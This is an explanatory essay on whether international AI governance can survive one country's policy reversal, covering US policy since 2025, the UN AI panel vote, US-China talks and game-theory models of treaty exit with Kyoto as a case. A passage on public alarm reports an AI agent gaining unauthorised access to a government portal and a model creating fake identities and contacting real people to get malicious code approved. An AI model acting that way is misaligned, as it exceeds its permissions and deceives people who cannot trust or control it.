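# Can international coordination protect AI governance when one country reverses course?

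## How one government's change of policy can damage shared AI rules

International AI governance is the effort by governments to set common rules for artificial intelligence, and mainly for the companies that build it. Most of it is recent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. No single treaty or organisation covers the field. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that none would, and that AI would get a "regime complex" instead: a patchwork of overlapping bodies, none with authority over the rest. (Whether one central body would do better is a dispute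 of its own.)

A regime here means the agreements, laws, standards and bodies through which several governments govern one subject. A reversal happens when a government abandons a policy that it had adopted or promised to others. The term does not imply blame, since the government usually regards the change as a correction. Reversal is also broader than withdrawal, which is the formal act of leaving a treaty or an international organisation. Without withdrawing, a government can stop enforcing a rule or stop sending anyone to the meetings.

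The Carnegie Endowment said one purpose of international AI rules was to provide a backstop when governments are "unable or unwilling to fulfill their regulatory responsibilities". This is a difficult role for them to fill, because the governments that might become unwilling also write the rules, fund the shared bodies and enforce the results at home. Companies and campaign groups often take part too, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that states still have the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out agreements.

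### Kinds of instrument

Natorski reviews several of the ways scholars classify the instruments of AI governance. Some separate hard law from soft law, or instruments of public origin from those of private origin. Others use longer lists that separate standards, international agreements and domestic laws with effects abroad. For studying reversals, it is useful to classify instruments by what a government has to do to escape them.

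A binding treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it, so a government that wants to leave must follow the exit procedure or break the law. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty on AI. Soft law, such as a summit declaration, is a commitment that states announce but have no legal duty to keep. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is soft law, and a government can drop it by doing nothing.

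A domestic law that applies to foreign companies is different, because only the state or union that passed it can repeal it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Other governments can lobby against the Act or threaten the EU over it, but they can't vote on it.

A technical standard specifies how to build, test or manage a product. Companies adopt it by choice, or because a customer or a law requires it. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. An expert network is a working relationship between specialists in different governments, such as the one between Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports their joint test of a new model from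 the Beijing company Moonshot AI. An expert network has the least legal protection of all, and lasts as long as both governments keep paying the staff and letting them talk to each other.

### Five routes of damage

When a government abandons a shared AI rule, the most direct damage is at home. States agree on a rule, and each then imposes it on the companies in its own territory. If one state stops, its developers are free of the rule, however many other states still apply it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the US government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended that requirement.

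A country that changes policy can also withdraw money and expertise. Shared institutions depend on the dues, borrowed staff and access that their members provide, and the Kimi K3 test illustrates what one partner can contribute. The two institutes gave the Chinese model a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. To measure the full capabilities of the closed American models, the testers ran them with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders can do only with the developer's help. If Washington shut CAISI or ended the partnership, the British institute would still have its own specialists, but it would have to negotiate that kind of access alone.

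Competition can also damage shared rules, though more slowly. A government that keeps strict rules after a rival drops them may loosen its own for fear that its companies will fall behind or investors will go elsewhere. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London institute Chatham House, describes such a shift in the EU, away from safety and towards "competitiveness". It attributes this to industry pressure, the wish for growth and fear of an American backlash, so only part of the shift is a response to Washington. Governments also relax AI rules without a foreign reversal. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that Chinese officials had already eased some rules, and their enforcement, for fear of stifling their own industry.

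Other governments may imitate a reversal because it makes the same step look respectable or because they want to stay close to the state that took it. Britain is the closest example in AI. Its new government had pledged to regulate AI but then, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, focused on winning American investment and making its business environment more like America's. Imitation differs from competition in that a government can imitate without having any developers to protect. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, and the word "contagion" covers both. It means that one state's withdrawal or weakening of rules makes the same step more likely elsewhere.

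The fifth route is active opposition. A government that has changed its mind can work against the regime from outside, or from inside if it keeps its seat. The European fear of an American backlash belongs here as much as under competition, since the threat alone can lead lawmakers to change a law. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that where many international bodies overlap, a dissatisfied state can more quietly weaken one by turning to a friendlier body or founding a rival.

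### Three tests of survival

A regime can survive a reversal in one sense and fail in another, so three senses of survival should be kept separate. Institutional survival means that the body or agreement still exists and operates. Survival of content means that the remaining members keep the rules as strict as before. Survival of effect means that the companies and states that create the risk still face real constraints.

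A hypothetical case shows how an agreement can survive one country's reversal but lose much of its effect. Ten states agree that before any company in their territory releases a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, an outside laboratory must check whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon. Only five companies train models that large, four in a state called Arland and one in Belmark. Arland then elects a government that repeals the law behind the test, so its four companies are no longer legally required to have their models checked. The other nine states are dismayed but remain committed to the agreement. They keep the secretariat open, cover Arland's share of the budget and renew the rule unchanged.

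The agreement passes the first two tests but fails the third. Laboratories used to check all five of the largest models and now check only one, while people in all ten states can use the other four over the internet. If Arland's companies are also ahead of Belmark's, the one model still being checked is probably the least dangerous of the five.

Small changes to the story would change the result. Belmark's company might complain that it alone bears the cost, and the nine might relax the rule to satisfy it. The regime would then lose its content too, although the annual meeting would still take place. Alternatively, Arland's four companies might continue the tests because their customers insist, in which case the effect would survive without Arland's government. But if the companies would have tested their models even without an agreement, the regime had little effect to lose.

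The first test is the easiest to apply, because anyone can see whether a secretariat still exists. Effect is harder to observe, particularly in AI. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. An outsider who wants to know whether a company still behaves as it did under the old rules often has to rely on what the company says.

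### Why AI is a hard case

AI is closer to Arland than climate policy is. No single country emits most of the world's greenhouse gases, so if one leaves a climate agreement, the remaining members still account for most of the problem.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States, though its data list some Google DeepMind models under Britain as well. As of the start of December 2026, the United States still leads. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a column by the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) on why American models are ahead again, reports that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, hold essentially the whole top ten in the latest ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.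 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47.

A looser definition lets in a few more countries. Stanford HAI counts "notable" models, which Epoch AI picks by hand for technical advance, historical importance or heavy citation. In 2025 the United States had 50 of these, China 30 and South Korea 5. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. (A model whose authors work in two countries can count for both.)

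Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is distributed even more unevenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. By Epoch AI's calculation, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Both location and ownership matter for rules, because a government can inspect data centres on its own soil and also has leverage over companies based there when they build abroad. China is unlikely to close the gap in chips soon, since Epoch AI expects its main chip designer, Huawei, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American company Nvidia.

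The American lead in models is much shorter than the lead in chips, and estimates of it vary with the test. Epoch AI put it at an average of seven months for 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about eight months behind. Kimi K3 appeared in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one kind of coding test. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Kimi K3 did worse in the joint British and American test. On 41 software flaws, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable American models did so about 20 times on average.

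By late November, Chinese models were said to be slipping back, by up to nine months according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Some of the apparent slip reflects a change in measurement. Artificial Analysis shifted its ranking towards harder software and research tasks at the end of October, and 祁 points out that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide a rough check because Chinese companies are strong in this area. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A lead of four to nine months fits most of the evidence.

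The American lead over China isn't fixed either. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that part of China's capability comes from the United States, through smuggled chips and through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute through 2025. So the effect of a change in American rules on the gap depends partly on what else the US government does about chips and model access. The short lead also makes reversal tempting, because a government whose companies are only months ahead can easily persuade itself that any rule will make them fall behind.

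The damage therefore depends heavily on which state reverses course. If Canada gave up its AI commitments tomorrow, it would release the makers of perhaps one notable model a year. The other members would lose some money and some good researchers, but few governments would feel any competitive pressure, and Canada could do little to punish those that stayed. A regime could plausibly still pass all three tests. When the United States reverses course, as it has in much of its AI diplomacy since 2025, damage can come through all five routes at once. The companies it releases make nearly all the frontier models. Other governments want access to those models, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that anxiety about access has already made middle-sized powers less keen on strict rules.

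The country that hosts the leading AI developers may also have less reason to stay in an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States gains nothing by binding its AI companies to a treaty, because it can pass domestic rules whenever it likes. That seems too strong, because a treaty might bind Chinese developers, which a US law cannot do. But Wilkinson and colleagues also say that China cannot accept outside inspection of confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Without inspection, the US government would have little reason to trust that China was complying.

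Population and wealth are a poor guide to which other states matter. Taiwan has no AI developer near the top of the rankings, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. A regime that relied on controlling the chip supply could therefore survive a reversal by Canada far more easily than one by Taiwan, even though Canada has more people and a larger economy.

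## The United States' turn away from AI coordination since 2025

The executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025 had required fairly little of AI companies. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. The order applied to companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. These companies had to tell the government about the training run, their safety test results, and their protections against theft of the model. The order did not let the government block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never completed it.

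The United States also supported international coordination on AI. Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

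Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed another, which told federal agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and in July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan subtitled "Winning the Race". *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) attributes the change to different views of the race with China. The Biden administration thought the United States could lead a race that had no end, so it made sense to manage the shared dangers along the way. The Trump administration thinks the race will have a winner, and on that view protections against bias or misinformation matter only if they affect who wins.

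Werbach also cautions that the two administrations have more in common than their rhetoric suggests. The Trump administration kept the government's technical work on AI safety but narrowed it to cybersecurity and alignment (whether a system does what its makers intended), where a failure could threaten national security.

### The Paris and Delhi summits

Three weeks after the revocation, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series Britain had started. France named it the AI Action Summit and widened its subject beyond safety to include jobs, energy use and public access to AI. The closing statement called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe, but imposed no obligations. About 60 countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused.

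Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. The British government had nearly the opposite complaint. It wanted the declaration to include more practical detail on global governance and more about national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, which the government denied. Britain's objections to the text were reasonable regardless of what the Americans did, but the American refusal to sign must have made it easier for Britain to refuse too.

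India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, named it the AI Impact Summit, and focused on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI.

The increase in signatures between Paris and Delhi did not reflect a softer American view of global rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and the head of the US delegation, told the Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because its commitments were voluntary and it gave no international body any power over companies.

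### The vote on the UN panel

The administration objected to the existence of two AI bodies that the United Nations General Assembly had agreed to create in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would have 40 experts and assess the technology's risks, opportunities and impact. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would give governments a place to discuss policy. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* (2025), the resolution passed by consensus, meaning that no member asked for a vote.

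The United States could have asked for a vote on the AI resolution. That same morning, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and it was the only country to vote against that text. American diplomats were willing to oppose a text alone, so their silence on the AI resolution looks like a choice to tolerate it.

That tolerance had ended by 12 February 2026, a month after Trump ordered his government out of dozens of international organisations. When the General Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, the United States requested a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel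 but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated.

The vote shows that the United States persuaded almost no other country to oppose the panel openly. It doesn't show that the whole world wants the panel, because 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The first panel's members serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029, so the panel should outlast Trump's presidency by about three weeks.

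The panel must produce an annual report summarising existing research, and its mandate covers only civilian uses of AI. The 2025 resolution requires the panel to present its reports to the Dialogue, which is scheduled to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments use the Dialogue to compare experience, and its discussions don't bind states or companies.

### The American case, and the Chinese and European positions

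The US representative gave two main reasons for voting no. She called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said that the organisation should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also argued that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

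This is hard to accept as a description of the panel, since a body that writes research summaries can't regulate anyone. A defender of the vote could reply that such bodies can lead to regulation. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. A government certain it will never want a global AI treaty has some reason to object early. But by objecting, it also gives up influence over what the experts study and how they work. Britain, for one, tried to use that influence. According to the UN summary, its representative urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreement, and to publish the procedures.

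In September 2026, Trump added a reason of his own when he dismissed fears that AI might threaten human existence as a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews. Chinese officials and state-backed media made the opposite accusation about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. They described his warnings as fearmongering meant to keep America ahead.

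China therefore gives only qualified support to strict AI rules, although it strongly supports UN bodies. Before the February vote, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for international frameworks that would give poorer states a fair part in shaping AI governance. China's representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI) as a "core issue". Xi has also called for shared rules and technical standards, most recently at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and China has proposed a new international organisation for AI. These proposals would give developing countries more access to AI and China more influence, but they don't clearly include inspections of Chinese laboratories.

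At the UN, the EU focused mostly on the panel's independence. At the vote it spoke for its 27 members and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea, all close American partners. It asked the experts to protect the panel's scientific excellence and independence, and said their legitimacy would depend on both. In August 2025 the EU had welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology. These positions place few demands on companies. Europe's demanding rules are in the EU's own AI Act, and Wilkinson and colleagues found that Europeans were losing some enthusiasm even for those.

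### What Trump and Xi agreed

While Washington was opposing the UN bodies, it was also building an arrangement with Beijing. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the September meeting they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists this agreement seventh of eight items.

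The two governments published separate accounts and gave the dialogue different names. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese list uses "AI Dialogue". The bigger gaps were in how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

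In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both the speech and Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

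Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit and three days after Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism.

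According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum would be. The next day Bessent gave a more definite version on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These promises differ, because a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but might well comply with the second.

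If Bessent's account is right, this is the most substantial result of the three meetings. Biden and Xi had agreed in late 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump's administration abandoned much of Biden's AI policy, but it seems to have taken up this idea and extended it to other military action. This is probably because neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake, whichever party is in office. However, neither side has published the terms, so it would be hard to show that either country had broken them.

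The talks suggest that the United States is not refusing all cooperation. The administration rejects rules made by large groups of states but accepts understandings with China, its one serious rival, provided they place no burden on American companies. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the September summit was useful because its working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The other 191 UN members benefit indirectly at best, because they have no seat in the dialogue and a future president could stop attending without notice.

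### What survived at the summits and the UN

The summits have survived the American refusal in Paris, and Switzerland has agreed to host the next one in Geneva in 2027.

The content of the AI summits has become weaker, most clearly in what companies promised at each one. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. In Delhi, leading developers promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. The Delhi promises are useful, but neither would require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

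It is harder to say how much of this dilution the United States caused. France had chosen its wider agenda for the Paris summit before Trump took office. India, like many developing countries, cared more about access to AI than about catastrophic risk. The summits would probably have moved away from safety under a President Harris too, but they might have moved less far if Washington had kept pressing for tests.

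The Seoul promises are also the closest the summits have come to constraining a frontier developer. The companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and Meta, Amazon and Microsoft each did so in the first half of February 2025. Trump had revoked the federal reporting rule only weeks earlier, so the non-binding promises outlasted the reversal at least long enough for these companies to publish. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before Seoul, and would presumably have kept them anyway. Each company decides for itself which risks are too high and can rewrite its framework when it likes, and no summit body checks whether the company follows it.

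The UN panel and Dialogue have also survived as institutions, and the American vote against them didn't change their mandates. But those mandates contained little that a developer might dislike. Governments had already removed military uses and any power to prescribe policy when they negotiated the text in 2025, which may be why the United States let it pass. The panel can't order a company to run a test or hand over its results, so the experts will have to rely heavily on what developers decide to publish. So far the UN bodies fail the test of effect, and they impose no requirements on AI companies that a country could lift.

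### Washington's partial return to oversight

In June 2026 the US government, acting alone, began to restrain frontier developers again. Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts these events and describes the result as licensing in practice.

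That seems right about the government's power, but not about its procedure. A licensing system normally has published criteria, so companies can find out in advance what they must do. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still keeping the details from the public in early November. In some ways this arrangement is stricter than Biden's order, which only required reports. It is also easier to undo, because it depends on how a few officials choose to use powers they already have.

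Members of Congress have proposed more durable measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals differ in how much they would require of developers before any harm occurs. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would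 not take effect for 18 months. None of the three was law as of 4 December 2026.

The simplest explanation for the return is that officials who had dismissed AI safety as a brake on innovation took it seriously once it looked like a national security problem. The dates support this. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The June order and the action against Anthropic came two months after the restriction. Cybersecurity was also one of the subjects the administration had kept when it narrowed the government's safety work.

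Public alarm grew later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June, and an Anthropic model that created fake identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. The Anthropic incident became public in August. The researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. After that, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for stricter regulation of frontier AI. These events may have helped the September talks with China and the bills in Congress, but most came too late to explain the June order.

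International commitments seem to have played little part in the executive order or the action against Anthropic. Both used American law, and no treaty or summit declaration required either of them. The agreement with China came three months later, so it cannot have caused them. They probably influenced the agreement instead, because a government that has started asking for models before release can more easily offer to exchange methods for testing them before release, as Bessent did.

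The case for an indirect influence through expertise is stronger. CAISI, the American centre that tests AI models, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced it around the time of the Bletchley summit, and it then worked within an international network of such institutes. When the Trump administration wanted to examine new models, it already had specialists who knew how. But Biden's executive order had given the government plenty of reason to set up a testing body even without a summit.

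The return to oversight also gave other countries no rights. When the Commerce Department acted on 12 June, Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to the two models along with everyone else. No agreement gave their governments a say in that decision or in the later one to restore access.

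## Why one departure can end an agreement, and when it does not

No court or police force can make a sovereign state stay in an agreement, so an agreement lasts only if its members want to keep it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when each member would be worse off if it left. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett worked out when such agreements can exist and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the problem. He was writing about pollution, but the reasoning applies wherever each state would like the others to restrain themselves while it continues as before.

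### Three members out of ten

Suppose each of N states can restrain itself, for instance by making its AI companies test new models. A state that does so loses c, and every state, including that one, gains b. Because b is smaller than c, no state comes out ahead by holding back alone. But if they all hold back, each receives N times b, which is larger than c, so every state is better off.

Suppose there are ten states, and each one that restrains itself loses 5 but provides a benefit of 2 to every state, including itself. If all ten restrain themselves, each receives 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. A state that stopped would still receive 18 from the other nine and lose nothing, so it would be 3 better off. The same is true with nine members, or eight, so the agreement keeps shrinking.

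The agreement stops shrinking at three members. Each of the three receives 6, pays 5 and keeps 1. If one left, the other two would each pay 5 to receive 4, so they would do better to stop. The leaver would then get nothing instead of 1, so none leaves. With four members, each earns 3 by staying, but a leaver earns 6 because the remaining three still gain by carrying on. So the fourth member leaves, and no outsider wants to take its place.

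In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number at or above c/b, which here is 2.5. If c/b is a whole number, that many members only break even, and Barrett assumes it takes one more. The total number of states makes no difference. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, use the same cost and benefit and get three members for any total of three or more states. In the ten-state example, three members and seven outsiders earn a combined 45, compared with 150 under full cooperation.

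The three members stay because each knows that the agreement would collapse without it. That is enough to keep a government in if it weighs the pros and cons, but not if a new president has promised to leave or a parliament refuses to pass the necessary law. That state then leaves even though it ends up worse off, and the other two stop cooperating as well.

An outsider could save the agreement by joining, and would get 1 instead of 0. But each of the seven outsiders would prefer that another join, because it would then get 6. And in AI, no outsider could replace the United States.

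*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows why only small groups of states can keep order by punishing cheats, even when the states deal with each other for years. Suppose a state cheats, and the others demand that it restrain itself for one round while they do not. With three states, the two punishers earn 2 each during that round and would earn only 1 each by forgiving the cheat at once, so they carry out the punishment. With ten states, the nine punishers would still earn 2 each by punishing, but they would earn 15 each by forgiving. They will therefore forgive, and a state that expects this has no reason to comply.

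Large agreements can still hold together, but mostly when they achieve little. In one of Barrett's examples, there are 150 states, and each state that takes part bears a cost of 149 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. All 150 can sustain the agreement, and each gains a net 1. If one state leaves, the rest gain nothing by continuing.

These results depend on strong simplifications. For example, Barrett assumes that all states are alike, which is plainly untrue of AI. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, note that economists reached their consensus that agreements will be small by working through examples with particular formulas. States that differ may form larger agreements, but *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reports a finding by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that such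 agreements are large only because they include countries that contribute little.

Treating restraint as all-or-nothing is also artificial. When members can choose how much to do, as in the models that *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes, they respond to a departure by doing less. A real agreement is therefore more likely to weaken after an exit than to end immediately.

### The Kyoto Protocol

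The Kyoto Protocol is a good test because it lost its most important member before it took effect. Adopted in December 1997, it required industrial countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average, mostly from 1990 levels, in the years 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for developing countries.

On 25 July 1997, the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 anyway, but never asked the Senate to approve it. President George W. Bush repudiated it in March 2001.

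Kyoto's future now depended on its entry-into-force threshold, the ratifications a treaty needs before it binds anyone. At least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1% and the others 63.9%, so the treaty could still take effect without the United States, but with only 8.9 percentage points to spare.

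The American refusal therefore strengthened the bargaining position of the countries that remained. Russia, with 17.4%, could block the treaty alone. Japan and Canada, with 8.5% and 3.3%, could block it together. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), these two worried that industry would move to countries without limits, and made generous credit for forests and other carbon "sinks" a condition of ratifying. They got the credit, which weakened the treaty. Russia ratified in November 2004, and Kyoto entered into force on 16 February 2005.

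So the largest member's departure did not end the agreement, though it would have in the three-member example. The main reason seems to be that staying required very little of many other members. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, and its 2005 emissions were 28.7% below that, which left it with spare permits to sell. Kyoto survived as an institution but lost some of its content. It had little effect on the United States, whose 2005 emissions were 16.3% above the 1990 level, compared with a target of 7% below. Barrett argues that global emissions would have kept rising even if every country had taken part and complied.

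Canada then reversed course while still in the treaty. It had ratified in 2002 with a target of 6% below 1990 levels, but by 2005 its emissions were 25% above them, and a new government gave up on the target. Under Kyoto's penalty, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the limit for that period needed the country's consent, so it could ask for a generous one and cancel out the penalty.

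Canada could also leave the Kyoto Protocol. Years earlier, Barrett had pointed out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a state that gives proper notice of withdrawal no longer has to comply, so rules against cheating do little if nothing deters leaving. Canada announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and it took effect a year later, about two weeks before the treaty's five-year commitment period ended.

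Canada's exit didn't end the Kyoto Protocol either. Japan and Russia did more damage by remaining members but refusing new targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting those targets entered into force on the last day of 2020, just as they expired. By then most governments had moved on to the Paris Agreement of 2015.

### Making it costly to stay outside

Kyoto's members had no way to penalize a country that stayed out. The ten-state example changes if members can penalize every outsider. A state that leaves saves the cost of 5 but loses the benefit of 2 from its own restraint, so it gains 3 before any penalty. Any penalty above 3 outweighs that gain, and the table uses a penalty of 4.

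| Members before the exit | A member that stays earns | A leaver earns without a penalty | A leaver earns with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 | 14 |

(If one of three members leaves, the agreement collapses, so nobody remains to impose the penalty.)

All ten states now want to stay. If a new government takes its country out anyway, the other nine get 13 each, 2 less than before. They would get 12 each by following it, so they stay.

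This assumes that the penalty is just as heavy when fewer states impose it, and that imposing it does not hurt the states that do so. Neither assumption holds for trade restrictions, the penalty usually proposed. Barrett and Dannenberg model five states with the same cost of 5 and benefit of 2. Members put tariffs on outsiders, and the outsiders retaliate. Free trade with another state is worth 1 in one version of the model and 3 in another. A trade war is worth 0.

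Their payoffs imply that an agreement may survive one departure or collapse after it, depending on the value of trade. When trade is worth 1, all five members earn 14 and a leaver would get 13, so no member gains by leaving alone. But if one state leaves anyway, the remaining four each earn 11 by staying and 12 by leaving, so they leave too and cooperation collapses. When trade is worth 3, the four each earn 17 by staying and 14 by leaving, so they stay. A second departure would end even this agreement, because the remaining three would each earn 12 by staying and 15 by leaving.

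William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on outsiders. He assumed that all countries would first agree not to retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that anyone would believe such a promise. They show that if countries do retaliate, a state gains by joining only if more than half of the others have joined.

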